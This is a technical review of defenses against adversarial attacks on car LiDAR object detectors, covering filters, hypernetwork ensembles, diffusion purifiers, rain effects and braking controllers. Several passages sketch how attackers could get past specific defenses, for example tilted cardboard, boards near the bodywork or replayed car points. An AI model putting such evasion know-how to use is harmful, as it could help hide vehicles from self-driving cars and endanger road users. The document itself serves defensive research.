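The team trained the network on KITTI scans containing objects from all four attacks, then tested it on scans where an attack had hidden the car from PIXOR. They used 60 scans for each attack and each of four distance ranges between 10 and 50 m. The table shows results averaged over distance.

| Attack | Recovered by surface estimation | Recovered by RLDef |
|---|---|---|
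| Common objects in chosen places (AdvLo) | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| Backdoor trigger on the roof (BALiDAR) | 90.8% | 78.3% |
| Optimized roof shape (Tu and colleagues) | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt roof shape (AE-Morpher) | 92.5% | 81.7% |

Surface estimation recovered at least 90% of the cars in 14 of the 16 combinations of attack and distance, and at least 88.3% in the other two. RLDef recovered 75.0% to 88.3%. The difference in speed was larger, with the new defense taking about 0.056 seconds per scan, including the detector, and RLDef taking 2.1 to 3.2 seconds. The shadow search by Hau and colleagues recovered 83.3% but took more than 17 seconds.

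In these tests, the defense faced attacks it had seen in training. When it was trained on two of the attacks and tested on the other two, it still recovered 86.7% to 91.7% of the cars. It was also trained on random clumps of points instead of real attacks, then tested against AdvLo. After training with large clumps, it recovered 90.0% of the cars at 10 to 20 m and 76.7% at 40 to 50 m. After training with smaller clumps, it recovered 85.0% and 71.6%. This is fairly good evidence that the network learned what cars look like, although it needs examples of attacks to work well at long range.

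The defense seldom made the detector mistake roadside objects for cars. In simulated drives past four kinds of object at 25 km/h, a false car appeared in 2.1% of scans for a bus shelter, 1.3% for a billboard, 1.1% for a traffic barricade and 0% for a traffic drum. At ten scans a second, 2.1% is about one false car every five seconds while the shelter is in view. A tracker that requires several detections in a row would ignore most of these if they were scattered.

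The speed depends on the computer. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, the defense and detector together took 0.09 seconds with PointPillars and 0.12 seconds with PIXOR. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second completes a scan every 0.1 seconds, so the PIXOR version is too slow for it, although Yan Zhang and colleagues describe both as real-time.

For the road tests, the team drove a 32-beam LiDAR toward a parked car. The figures each come from 30 scans in which the attack had worked, except those for the moving car, which are averages over repeated samples of 30 scans.

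| Road test | Hidden cars recovered |
|---|---|
| Parked sedan, three places, two attacks | 86.7% to 93.3% |
| Parked SUV | 93.3% |
| Parked van | 80.0% |
| Another car passing by | 90.0% |
| Target moving at 25 or 40 km/h | 87.5% to 91.1% |

The sedan results are encouraging because the team had trained the network only on KITTI, which was recorded with a different LiDAR and does not include this car. The van had the lowest recovery rate, 80%, even though the team had added vans to the training data. That is 24 of 30 scans, so the true rate could be well above or below 80%. But a low rate is plausible, because a defense that expects an ordinary car should have trouble with unusual vehicles, and the team did not test trucks, trailers or motorcycles. The test with a passing car took 0.442 seconds per scan, about ten times as long as the other road tests. The team does not explain this, and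 it may be a misprint.

The experiments also did not include an attacker who knows the defense. Because the defense keeps any point within 28 cm of the estimated surface, such an attacker could search for positions that hide the car and lie within that distance, for example by fixing flat boards to the bodywork. The network that estimates the surface might also be vulnerable, because its input includes the attacker's points. An attacker with a copy of the network could look for objects that make it estimate the car's surface in the wrong place, so that the defense deletes the real car's points and keeps the false ones.

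When the defense fails, the vehicle may have no warning. RLDef slows the vehicle as soon as it finds a suspicious cluster, but Yan Zhang and colleagues argue against changing the vehicle's behavior on that evidence alone. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) criticizes such defenses for implicitly assuming they will work in most cases, and examines whether the vehicle's safety controllers can cope when the defenses fail.

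### Two filters without a neural network

*Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with two simple rules. Its method, DPP, uses the same kind of trigger, then converts the suspicious cluster to a range image.

The first filter compares the distance in each cell with the distances in the cells above, below, left and right, and keeps the cell only if at least one of them differs by more than 0.2 m. Cardboard and the smooth facets of a printed shape give nearly the same distance in neighboring cells, so the filter removes most of their points. A car has edges and sloping surfaces where the distance jumps, and the filter keeps those points.

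The second filter checks each row of points, meaning the points from one laser beam. It keeps a row only if the row contains at least ten consecutive points whose distances steadily rise, steadily fall, or change by less than 5 cm from one point to the next. Real surfaces usually produce such runs. When an attacker's laser adds points one by one, their distances tend to jump back and forth, so the filter deletes their rows.

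The table shows the share of points that survive. In this laser attack, the attacker hides a car by adding points around it, not by erasing the car's own points.

| Points | After the first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Car and other genuine points in the cluster | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Cardboard in chosen places | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Optimized roof shape | 21.3% | 7.0% |
| Points added by a laser | 22.4% | 1.3% |

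DPP deletes more than two thirds of the genuine points, but the detector found over 95% of the vehicles when the team applied both filters to 400 clean scans. The points that remain affect the detector more than average. The team scored each point by how strongly it affected the predicted box, and the average score was about a quarter higher after DPP than after random deletion of the same number of points. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) describes an early defense for single objects that instead deletes the points that affect the output most, on what it calls the "crude assumption" that those are the attacker's.

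The researchers attacked 400 KITTI scans and counted how often each defense let PointPillars detect a hidden car again. The table also includes Hyper3Def, an earlier defense from the same group that changes the detector instead of the scan.

| Attack | SRS | DPP | Hyper3Def |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard in chosen places | 2.2% | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| Optimized roof shape | 29.7% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| Points added by a laser | 43.4% | 94.6% | 72.1% |

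DPP is much better than random deletion, and it beats Hyper3Def against the laser. But the scoring is lenient, because a box counts as a detection if its IoU with the true car, seen from above, is just over 0.1. For a car 3.9 m long, a box of the right size could be almost 3.2 m too far forward and still count. Detections this rough are enough to warn the vehicle of an obstacle, but they don't show that the detector can place the car accurately after losing most of its points.

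The target cars were all oncoming. An oncoming car often shows its sloping hood and one side, which gives the first filter the differences in distance it needs. A van seen from directly behind is mostly flat and upright, like a piece of cardboard, so the filter might delete nearly all of it. The paper reports no separate results for this view.

DPP needs no graphics card. These are the times per scan without the search for the suspicious cluster:

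| Defense | Workstation | Jetson Orin |
|---|---|---|
| SRS | 0.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| DPP | 2.2 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Hyper3Def | 20.4 ms | 168 ms |
| RLDef | 2,523 ms | 7,623 ms |

Yihan Xu and colleagues did not have the code for surface estimation, so they estimate that it takes about 50 ms on the workstation. Their timing leaves out the search for suspicious clusters, which may take longer than DPP itself. In the group's earlier study, RLDef took 405 ms per scan on a workstation even without an attack, compared with 10.5 ms for the detector alone, and the researchers attributed this to its slow cluster search. Yan Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search in less than 56 ms, so a faster version is possible. A fair test of DPP's speed would include the search and the second run of the detector.

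The road test is too small to support firm conclusions. The team placed cardboard around a parked SUV, drove toward it with a 128-beam LiDAR and chose ten scans in which the attack had worked. DPP recovered the car in eight scans, Hyper3Def in nine and SRS in none. The difference between eight and nine is not meaningful. DPP's two failures were at long range, where the car had too few points left after filtering.

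The team left adaptive attacks to future work and expects that carefully built objects could get some points past the filters. Tilting the cardboard might be enough. At 20 m, neighboring beams of Waymo's LiDAR are about 11 cm apart, so on a board that leans back more than about 61 degrees from upright, the distance changes by over 0.2 m from one beam to the next, and the board's points pass the first filter. They also pass the second filter if the board is at least half a meter wide, because the distances along each row of a flat board change smoothly. The attacker would still have to find a tilted position that hides the car, and nobody has reported trying.

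### Changing the detector instead of the scan

AdvLo and the optimized shapes depend on testing many candidates against a copy of the victim's detector. Hyper3Def, the 2025 defense by Yihan Xu, Guo and colleagues, makes that copy less useful by generating new detectors while the car drives.

It uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns 256 random numbers into weights for two layers in each of the three main groups of layers in PointPillars, and the other layers stay unchanged. Generating four detectors takes about 1.2 ms, while training one from scratch takes about ten hours. Training penalizes the hypernetwork for inaccurate detectors and for detectors whose weights are too similar, since four detectors that make the same mistakes would be no better than one.

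The software then combines the results in four steps:

1. All four detectors process the scan, and the software collects their vehicle boxes.
2. It groups boxes whose centers are within 0.9 m of each other and drops any group with fewer than two boxes.
3. It averages the position and size of the boxes in each group and chooses the heading by majority vote.
4. If the original detector reported a box that overlaps the average, with an IoU above 0.2 seen from above, the software uses the original box instead.

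The last step is needed because the generated detectors place boxes less precisely. On clean KITTI scans, AP was 83.37 for the original detector, 73.31 for the combined result and 83.01 after the replacement.

Unlike the trigger, this method can catch ghosts as well as hidden cars, because a ghost has to fool at least two of the four detectors. Requiring more votes would stop more ghosts but miss more real cars.

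The team tested attackers who knew different amounts about the defense. One had only the original detector, and another had a single detector generated earlier by the hypernetwork. The strongest had both the original detector and the hypernetwork, and optimized the attack against a group of detectors it had generated itself. The table gives Hyper3Def's worst result for each type of attack, as the share of attacks that succeeded against PointPillars.

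| Defense | Cardboard hides a car | Laser-added points hide a car | Laser creates a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| SRS | 59.5% | 49.4% | 20.3% |
| RLDef | 3.2% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Detector retrained on cardboard attacks | 7.1% | 27.3% | 71.4% |
| Detector retrained on ghost attacks | 88.5% | 77.2% | 5.6% |
| Detector retrained on all three | 38.3% | 58.1% | 52.0% |
| Four fixed detectors | 55.8% | 45.4% | 46.5% |
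| Hyper3Def | 14.3% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

An attacker who can choose the type of attack will use whichever works best, so the researchers judge each defense by the highest attack success rate against it. That rate is 24.2% for Hyper3Def and at least 55% for every other defense in the table. RLDef is far better against hiding attacks, but those attackers did not adapt to its search.

A single defense struggles to both find cars despite odd extra points and reject ghosts, because training a detector for the first goal made it accept more ghosts, and training it for the second made it miss more real cars. The detectors in ATLAS showed a similar trade-off.

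Hyper3Def has a serious gap, which its designers acknowledge. An attacker can replay the recorded points of a real car without knowing anything about the detector. Sun and colleagues fooled three very different detectors by copying partly hidden cars, so Hyper3Def's four versions of PointPillars, which share some layers, would probably accept such copies too. Hyper3Def's designers suggest checking whether the object's appearance changes correctly as the vehicle moves, but they did not test this.

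Hyper3Def was also less effective for smaller road users. It cut the success rate of attacks that create a ghost pedestrian only from 85% to 50%, and of attacks that hide a real pedestrian only from 40% to 30%.

On the road, the team placed cardboard on tripods next to a parked SUV and recorded it with a 128-beam LiDAR on a cart. They tested Hyper3Def+, a version that generates the four detectors only when a small network flags a possible attack. It recovered the car in 19 of 24 cases: five of seven successful attacks from a fixed position, eight of 11 positions along a path, and all six positions where the attack worked on another organization's vehicle.

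On one Jetson Orin, Hyper3Def+ took 132 ms per scan without an attack and 265 ms during one. The researchers calculate that two of these computers could process 15 scans a second in normal driving but only about 7.6 during an attack. The LiDAR produces ten scans a second, so the two computers would fall behind during an attack.

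## How far can the reported defense results be trusted?

Most defenses in the earlier sections were tested against attacks that existed before the defense did. A real attacker could study the defense before designing an attack. When researchers retested image purifiers against attacks designed this way, accuracy was much lower than first reported. Few LiDAR defenses have had a similar test.

### How a defense can look stronger than it is

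A white-box attack improves its input in small steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD):

x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the network's error L, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back inside the limit on how much the attacker may change the input.

A gradient-based attack fails when the gradient is zero or misleading. Suppose a purifier rounds every coordinate to the nearest 10 cm. Moving a point from 12.31 m to 12.32 m leaves the rounded value at 12.3 m, so the detector's output does not change and the gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the evaluator records a perfect defense. But moving the point to 12.36 m would change the rounded value to 12.4 m, which might make the detector miss the car.

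Evaluators have two standard remedies. One is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier to get the output but computes the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this gives the detector's gradient at 12.3 m, which shows whether moving the point toward 12.4 m would help the attack. This approximation is reasonable when the purifier changes its input only slightly.

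The second remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. The evaluator purifies the same input several times, computes a gradient each time and changes the input in the direction of the average gradient. If four runs give gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for one coordinate, the average is 0.2, so the attack increases that coordinate.

Combining many attack steps with repeated random runs takes a lot of computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used 20 attack steps with eight random runs each, which meant running the whole defense 160 times for every recording. The team left one competing purifier out of the test because it was too slow.

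### Image purifiers lost much of their reported accuracy

A diffusion purifier calls its network many times, and an exact gradient through all those calls needs more memory than most computers have. Earlier evaluators therefore used BPDA or the adjoint method, a numerical shortcut that can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a version of the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps. They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

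| Purifier | Earlier kind of attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| ADP (similar to diffusion) | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO (implicit function) | 47.2% | 0% |

The defenses were the same in both columns. DISCO's result raises doubts about IF-Defense, which also relies on implicit functions and did better than PointDP in the comparison by Gülşen and colleagues. DISCO purifies images, so its collapse does not prove that a point cloud purifier would collapse too, but it is a good reason to try the same attack on IF-Defense.

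Later work lowered the figures further. *ADBM* (2024) reports 71.29% for DiffPure as first published, 51.13% with Lee and Kim's procedure, and 45.83% with a full-gradient attack.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found two more reasons why these numbers were too high. One was faulty software. In one case, rounding made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. The other was that most tests purified each attacked image only once. If an attacked image fools the classifier after 20% of its random purifications, the defense will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of fooling the classifier at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer*. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and counted the defense as failing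 on an image if any of several purifications failed, accuracy fell below 17.19%.

That way of counting is too strict for driving. When a car has cardboard on its roof, the defense purifies ten new scans of it a second, but a tracker will not lose the car if the detector misses it in one scan out of ten. A LiDAR test should report how often purification fails and how many failures occur in a row.

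Kassis and colleagues then had the defense purify several copies of each image and take a majority vote, which restored part of the protection. When they attacked this version by changing neighboring pixels together instead of one by one, accuracy dropped to about 0%. A change shared by a whole patch survives the noise, like the 10 cm bulge on a bumper, and an object on a roof also adds a solid patch of neighboring points. *TARO* (2026) measured 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack. It reports that its own purifier remained substantially more robust, but that claim needs the same independent testing as DiffPure's.

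Diffusion purifiers may get much of their protection from the random noise they add. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers with access to the random elements and concluded that the purifiers had mostly been avoiding effective attacks, not removing the attacker's changes. The randomness does protect a car on the road, because a roadside attacker cannot know its random numbers, but the attacker only needs a change that works for most of the numbers the car might draw.

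### No comparable test for LiDAR scenes

Nobody appears to have published a similar re-evaluation of LiDARPure or LiDAR-SPD. *Mirage* (2026) calls the behavior of older purifiers such as DUP-Net and IF-Defense in 3D detection "largely uncharacterized".

Computing time is one obstacle. Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps with 20 random runs per step, or 4,000 runs per image. LiDARPure takes 1.31 seconds per scan, so the same test would take about 87 minutes per scan, not counting the time to compute gradients. On one graphics card, 100 scans would take about six days, which is slow but well within reach of a research group.

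*Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) attacked PointDP through its latent features. LiDARPure depends on similar features, so a similar attack is an obvious first test of its defense.

According to a survey cited in *Mirage*, rotating the scan protected detectors best among several simple geometric changes, but all of them gave little protection once the attacker knew which change the defender used.

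Hyper3Def has probably had the most thorough adaptive test of any LiDAR defense that can run during driving. Yihan Xu and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose with the attacker's knowledge, as the table shows.

| What the attacker has | Cardboard hides a car | Laser-added points hide a car | Laser creates a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original detector | 5.2% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| One generated detector | 9.2% | 4.8% | 17.3% |
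| The original detector and the hypernetwork | 14.3% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

A test with only the first attacker would have put the ghost success rate at about 4% instead of 24%.

Even this test may have been too easy on the defense. With Hyper3Def+, the attacker also has to fool the small network that flags attacks. Attacks that tried to hide a car by adding points with a laser succeeded 21.4% of the time when the attacker had the original detector and the hypernetwork behind the flagging network. When the attacker also had the hypernetwork that generates the detectors, success fell to 10.4%. An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so the drop means the search missed attacks that would have worked. Xu and colleagues think optimizing against both networks at once was too complicated, and they sensibly report the higher figure, though a better search might exceed it.

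### What each kind of defense has faced

In the table, a laser "erases" a car when it suppresses the car's real returns. The last three columns cover tests with real sensors, against attackers who knew the defense, and on data other than KITTI.

| Defense | Ghost created by a laser | Car erased by a laser | Car hidden by an object | Real sensor | Adaptive attacker | Beyond KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
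| Randomized firing times | Helps, depending on the detector | Fails against HFR | No effect | Yes | Yes, HFR gets through | Yes |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Helps little | Stops HFR, fails against A-HFR | No effect | Yes | Yes, A-HFR gets through | Yes |
| Waveform repair (PULSAR-Net) | Not tested | Recovers 73% to 92% of vehicles | No effect | Yes, one model | No | Yes |
| Alarm for gaps in the scan | No effect | Finds fully emptied sectors; untested on HFR | No effect | Yes, one model | No | Own scans |
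| CARLO and Shadow-Catcher | Work at short range | No help; CARLO can make it worse | No effect | No road test | Limited | CARLO near chance on nuScenes |
| Local objectness predictor (Xiao and colleagues) | Removes at least 70% in most cases | No effect | No effect | Simulator | Yes, with weaker results | Simulator |
| Shadow search | No effect | Fails if no points remain | Recovers 83% of cars | No road test | No | Wet-road scans |
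| Motion checks (3D-TC2, ADoPT) | Catch over 97% of dense fake cars that last one scan | Not tested | No effect | No | No | nuScenes |
| A second LiDAR, on the same car or another | One simulated ghost | Cuts success by 55% to 83% | Not tested | Simulator | No | Simulator |
| Diffusion repair (LiDARPure, LiDAR-SPD) | Unclear | Cannot refill an empty region | Unclear | No road test | Not established | Not established |
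| Deleting points in a suspicious cluster (RLDef, surface estimation, DPP) | No effect | Fails if no points remain | Recovers 75% to 97% of cars | Yes, mostly parked cars | No | Own road scans |
| Hyper3Def | 24% still succeed | Not tested | 14% still succeed | Yes, with cardboard | Yes | Own road scans |

The percentages come from different detectors, attacks and rules for counting a detection, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The table's blank areas are more informative than the percentages. No defense in the table has worked against all three attacks, and in most tests with an adaptive attacker, a substantial share of attacks got past the defense.

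A car would therefore need several defenses, and their false alarms and delays add up. If three independent checks each raise a false alarm on 1% of scans, about 3% of scans will trigger at least one false alarm.

### What delays and false alarms cost

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car covers 15 m for every second a defense needs to find a hidden vehicle. The table uses about 0.056 seconds for surface estimation, 2.9 seconds for RLDef and 17.1 seconds for the shadow search, in line with the tests by Yan Zhang and colleagues. The last column adds the 18.75 m the car needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

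| Defense | Distance covered during processing | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Surface estimation | 0.8 m | 20 m |
| RLDef | 44 m | 62 m |
| Shadow search | 257 m | 275 m |

A defense that needs 62 m has to work with very few points, and at 275 m it would have none.

RLDef reduces the problem by slowing the car early, but the reported times were measured on fast computers. On a Jetson Orin, Xu and colleagues found that RLDef took 8.1 seconds per scan during an attack. A car at this speed travels 122 m in that time.

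The number of false alarms depends on how often the check runs. A LiDAR that makes ten scans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a check that runs on every scan with a 1% false alarm rate raises 360 false alarms an hour. Real attacks are rare. If a car drives for 1,000 hours and is attacked once for three seconds, the check raises about 360,000 false alarms and at most 30 genuine ones.

A simple remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But errors tend to repeat from scan to scan. If half of all alarms recur in the next scan, the 360 alarms an hour form about 180 runs. A quarter of those runs last at least three scans, which leaves about 45 false alarms an hour. Papers seldom report run lengths with their false alarm rates, so it's hard to know which estimate is closer.

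### Rain weakens the checks on ghosts

KITTI contains little bad weather, and the tests in the table ran almost entirely on dry roads. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that rain weakens occlusion, shadow and motion checks.

Rain has two effects on a scan. Drops scatter and absorb the laser light on its way out and back. The team models the strength of an echo from distance z as

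P(z) = (ρ/z²) · exp(−2 · 0.01 · R^0.6 · z),

where ρ is the surface's reflectivity and R is the rainfall in millimeters an hour. At 20 m, an echo keeps about 35% of its dry-weather strength in light rain (5 mm an hour) and 5% in heavy rain (30 mm an hour). An attacker's pulse crosses the rain only once, so by the same formula it would keep about 21% in heavy rain.

The second effect matters more for the defenses. A thin film of water makes the road reflect light away from the sensor, as a mirror would. In the team's heavy-rain data, the number of road points beyond 12 m fell by more than 90%.

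If the wet road returns nothing, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher treat the space behind a ghost as a genuine shadow. In tests with ghosts at 10 m or more on wet roads, at most about 10% of the points along the relevant rays lay behind the box, and usually none did when the attacker added 20 points or fewer. Real objects can reach 70% to 90% in CARLO's test, so these ghosts pass easily. Shadow-Catcher also accepted ghosts as real. The shadow search reported small groups of false points as hidden objects, so an attacker could trigger false alarms with about ten points.

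This part of the argument is convincing because a clear mechanism and measurements both support it. It also applies after the rain has stopped, since the team attributes the failures mainly to the wet road rather than to the rate of rainfall. But the failures begin at about 10 m, which is farther than the distances at which the designers had tested CARLO or claimed that Shadow-Catcher works.

The claim about motion checks is weaker. Capraru and colleagues did not run 3D-TC2 or ADoPT in rain. They point out that a target 13 m away returned between 50 and 100 points as rainfall varied from 40 to 10 mm an hour, and that rainfall can jump from 2 to 12 mm an hour in less than 30 seconds. But ADoPT compares scans over one second, in which such a jump changes the rainfall by only about 0.3 mm an hour. Random loss of points between scans could still cause trouble, but that needs to be measured.

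The team's simulations also do not show that rain makes ghosts easier to create. The team placed ghosts 10 to 24 m ahead of two simulated LiDARs and ran PointPillars on the resulting scans. By the most lenient measure, 20 points created a ghost every time even in dry weather. With the 16-beam sensor in heavy rain, the success rate at 20 to 24 m fell to 20%. Every rate in the results is a multiple of 20%, which suggests only five test positions per distance range. The simulator did not model wet roads, so the team could not use it to test the defenses.

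### When the braking software receives the errors

A defense's success rate per scan is not enough to tell whether the car will crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a preprint of December 2025, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl studied the last step, the software that decides when to brake. They simulated an emergency brake and an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. They inserted errors directly into the detector's output instead of attacking the point cloud.

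The emergency brake acts when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 12 m/s, this happens at a gap of 14.4 m. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 12 m, so the car stops 2.4 m short of the obstacle. If braking starts 0.6 seconds late, only 7.2 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s (27 km/h).

A delay of that size occurred in the simulations. When the car ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, the software treated it as a new object when it came back and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The cars collided in 27.3% of these highway runs. The team ran 720 drives without errors and reports no collisions in the scenarios it lists.

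Ghosts caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of those cases the ghost lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Objects that flickered in and out made the car brake and release repeatedly in 52.4% of runs. A purification defense that recovers a hidden car in some scans but loses it in others produces the same flicker. If a defense recovers a car in 90% of scans and its failures are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of missing the car four scans in a row during a five-second attack. Long runs of misses would be much more likely if failures clustered at certain distances or angles.

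Ganiuly and colleagues then changed only the braking software:

- Requiring an object to appear in three scans in a row before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%.
- Slowing down when detections became unstable cut collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% in the highway runs with a vanishing car, and made trips 6.8% longer on average.

The first change works only against brief errors, since a lasting ghost would get past it after 0.3 seconds.

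The exact percentages are harder to believe than the mechanism, a controller that loses track of a car after a short gap. The paper does not name the simulator. Without errors, the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet the emergency brake, which has a 1.2-second threshold, fired in 6.1% of runs. The detector may have underestimated some distances, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

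### Pedestrians and robots

Most tests measure success on cars, and those that include people usually show weaker protection. Hyper3Def helped pedestrians little but did better for cyclists, cutting the success rate of attacks that create a ghost cyclist from 60% to 25%, and of attacks that hide a real one from 50% to 16.6%. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. *Mirage* adds that strong outlier filters delete the few points on distant pedestrians and cyclists, so a purifier may protect cars but make the people around them harder to detect.

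None of the defenses in the table has results from a robot in a warehouse, home or hospital. Indoor floors stay dry and distances are short, which should help shadow checks. But walls and furniture close behind a person leave little room for a shadow, and Shadow-Catcher already raises false alarms outdoors when this happens. LiDARPure's delay could be acceptable on a slow robot, which at 1 m/s covers only 1.3 m while one scan is processed.

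### What LiDAR-SHIELD measures

In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) released a tool that makes attacks easier to repeat. Attack code usually works only with one team's detector and software. With this tool, the detector stays on its own system and handles requests for basic information, predictions and gradients, so the same attacks can run on any detector, with or without gradients.

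The tool can move, delete or inject points, or run LiDAttack, a black-box search for a few harmful points. It reports the share of clean mAP that remains after the attack and the Chamfer distance, which measures how much the attack changed the point cloud. This table shows the remaining mAP on KITTI.

| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Points shifted by up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% |
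| 1.5% of points removed | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| 300 points added (limit 0.5 m) | 65.3% | 75.8% |

Chandorkar and colleagues found the reverse on nuScenes, where shifted points hurt voxel detectors most and added points hurt PointPillars most. LiDAttack lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.4 to 52.5. That drop is larger than Chandorkar and colleagues usually saw, but smaller than Chen and colleagues' success rates suggest. A shared tool could help identify which differences between the tests cause these disagreements.

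In the tool's own segmentation tests, the gradient attack lowered a network's score from 64.7 to 38.3, while a black-box attack with the same limit on changes lowered it to 19.5. The gradient attack was therefore probably too weak, as in the tests of adversarially trained classifiers.

LiDAR-SHIELD did not test any defense or physical attack, but a developer could put a purifier and a detector behind the same three requests and attack them as one system. If the purifier blocks gradients, the developer would have to supply a BPDA approximation. If the purifier is random, the tool would have to average over repeated runs. A low Chamfer distance does not mean that a LiDAR could have recorded the points, because a few points placed behind a wall barely change the distance.
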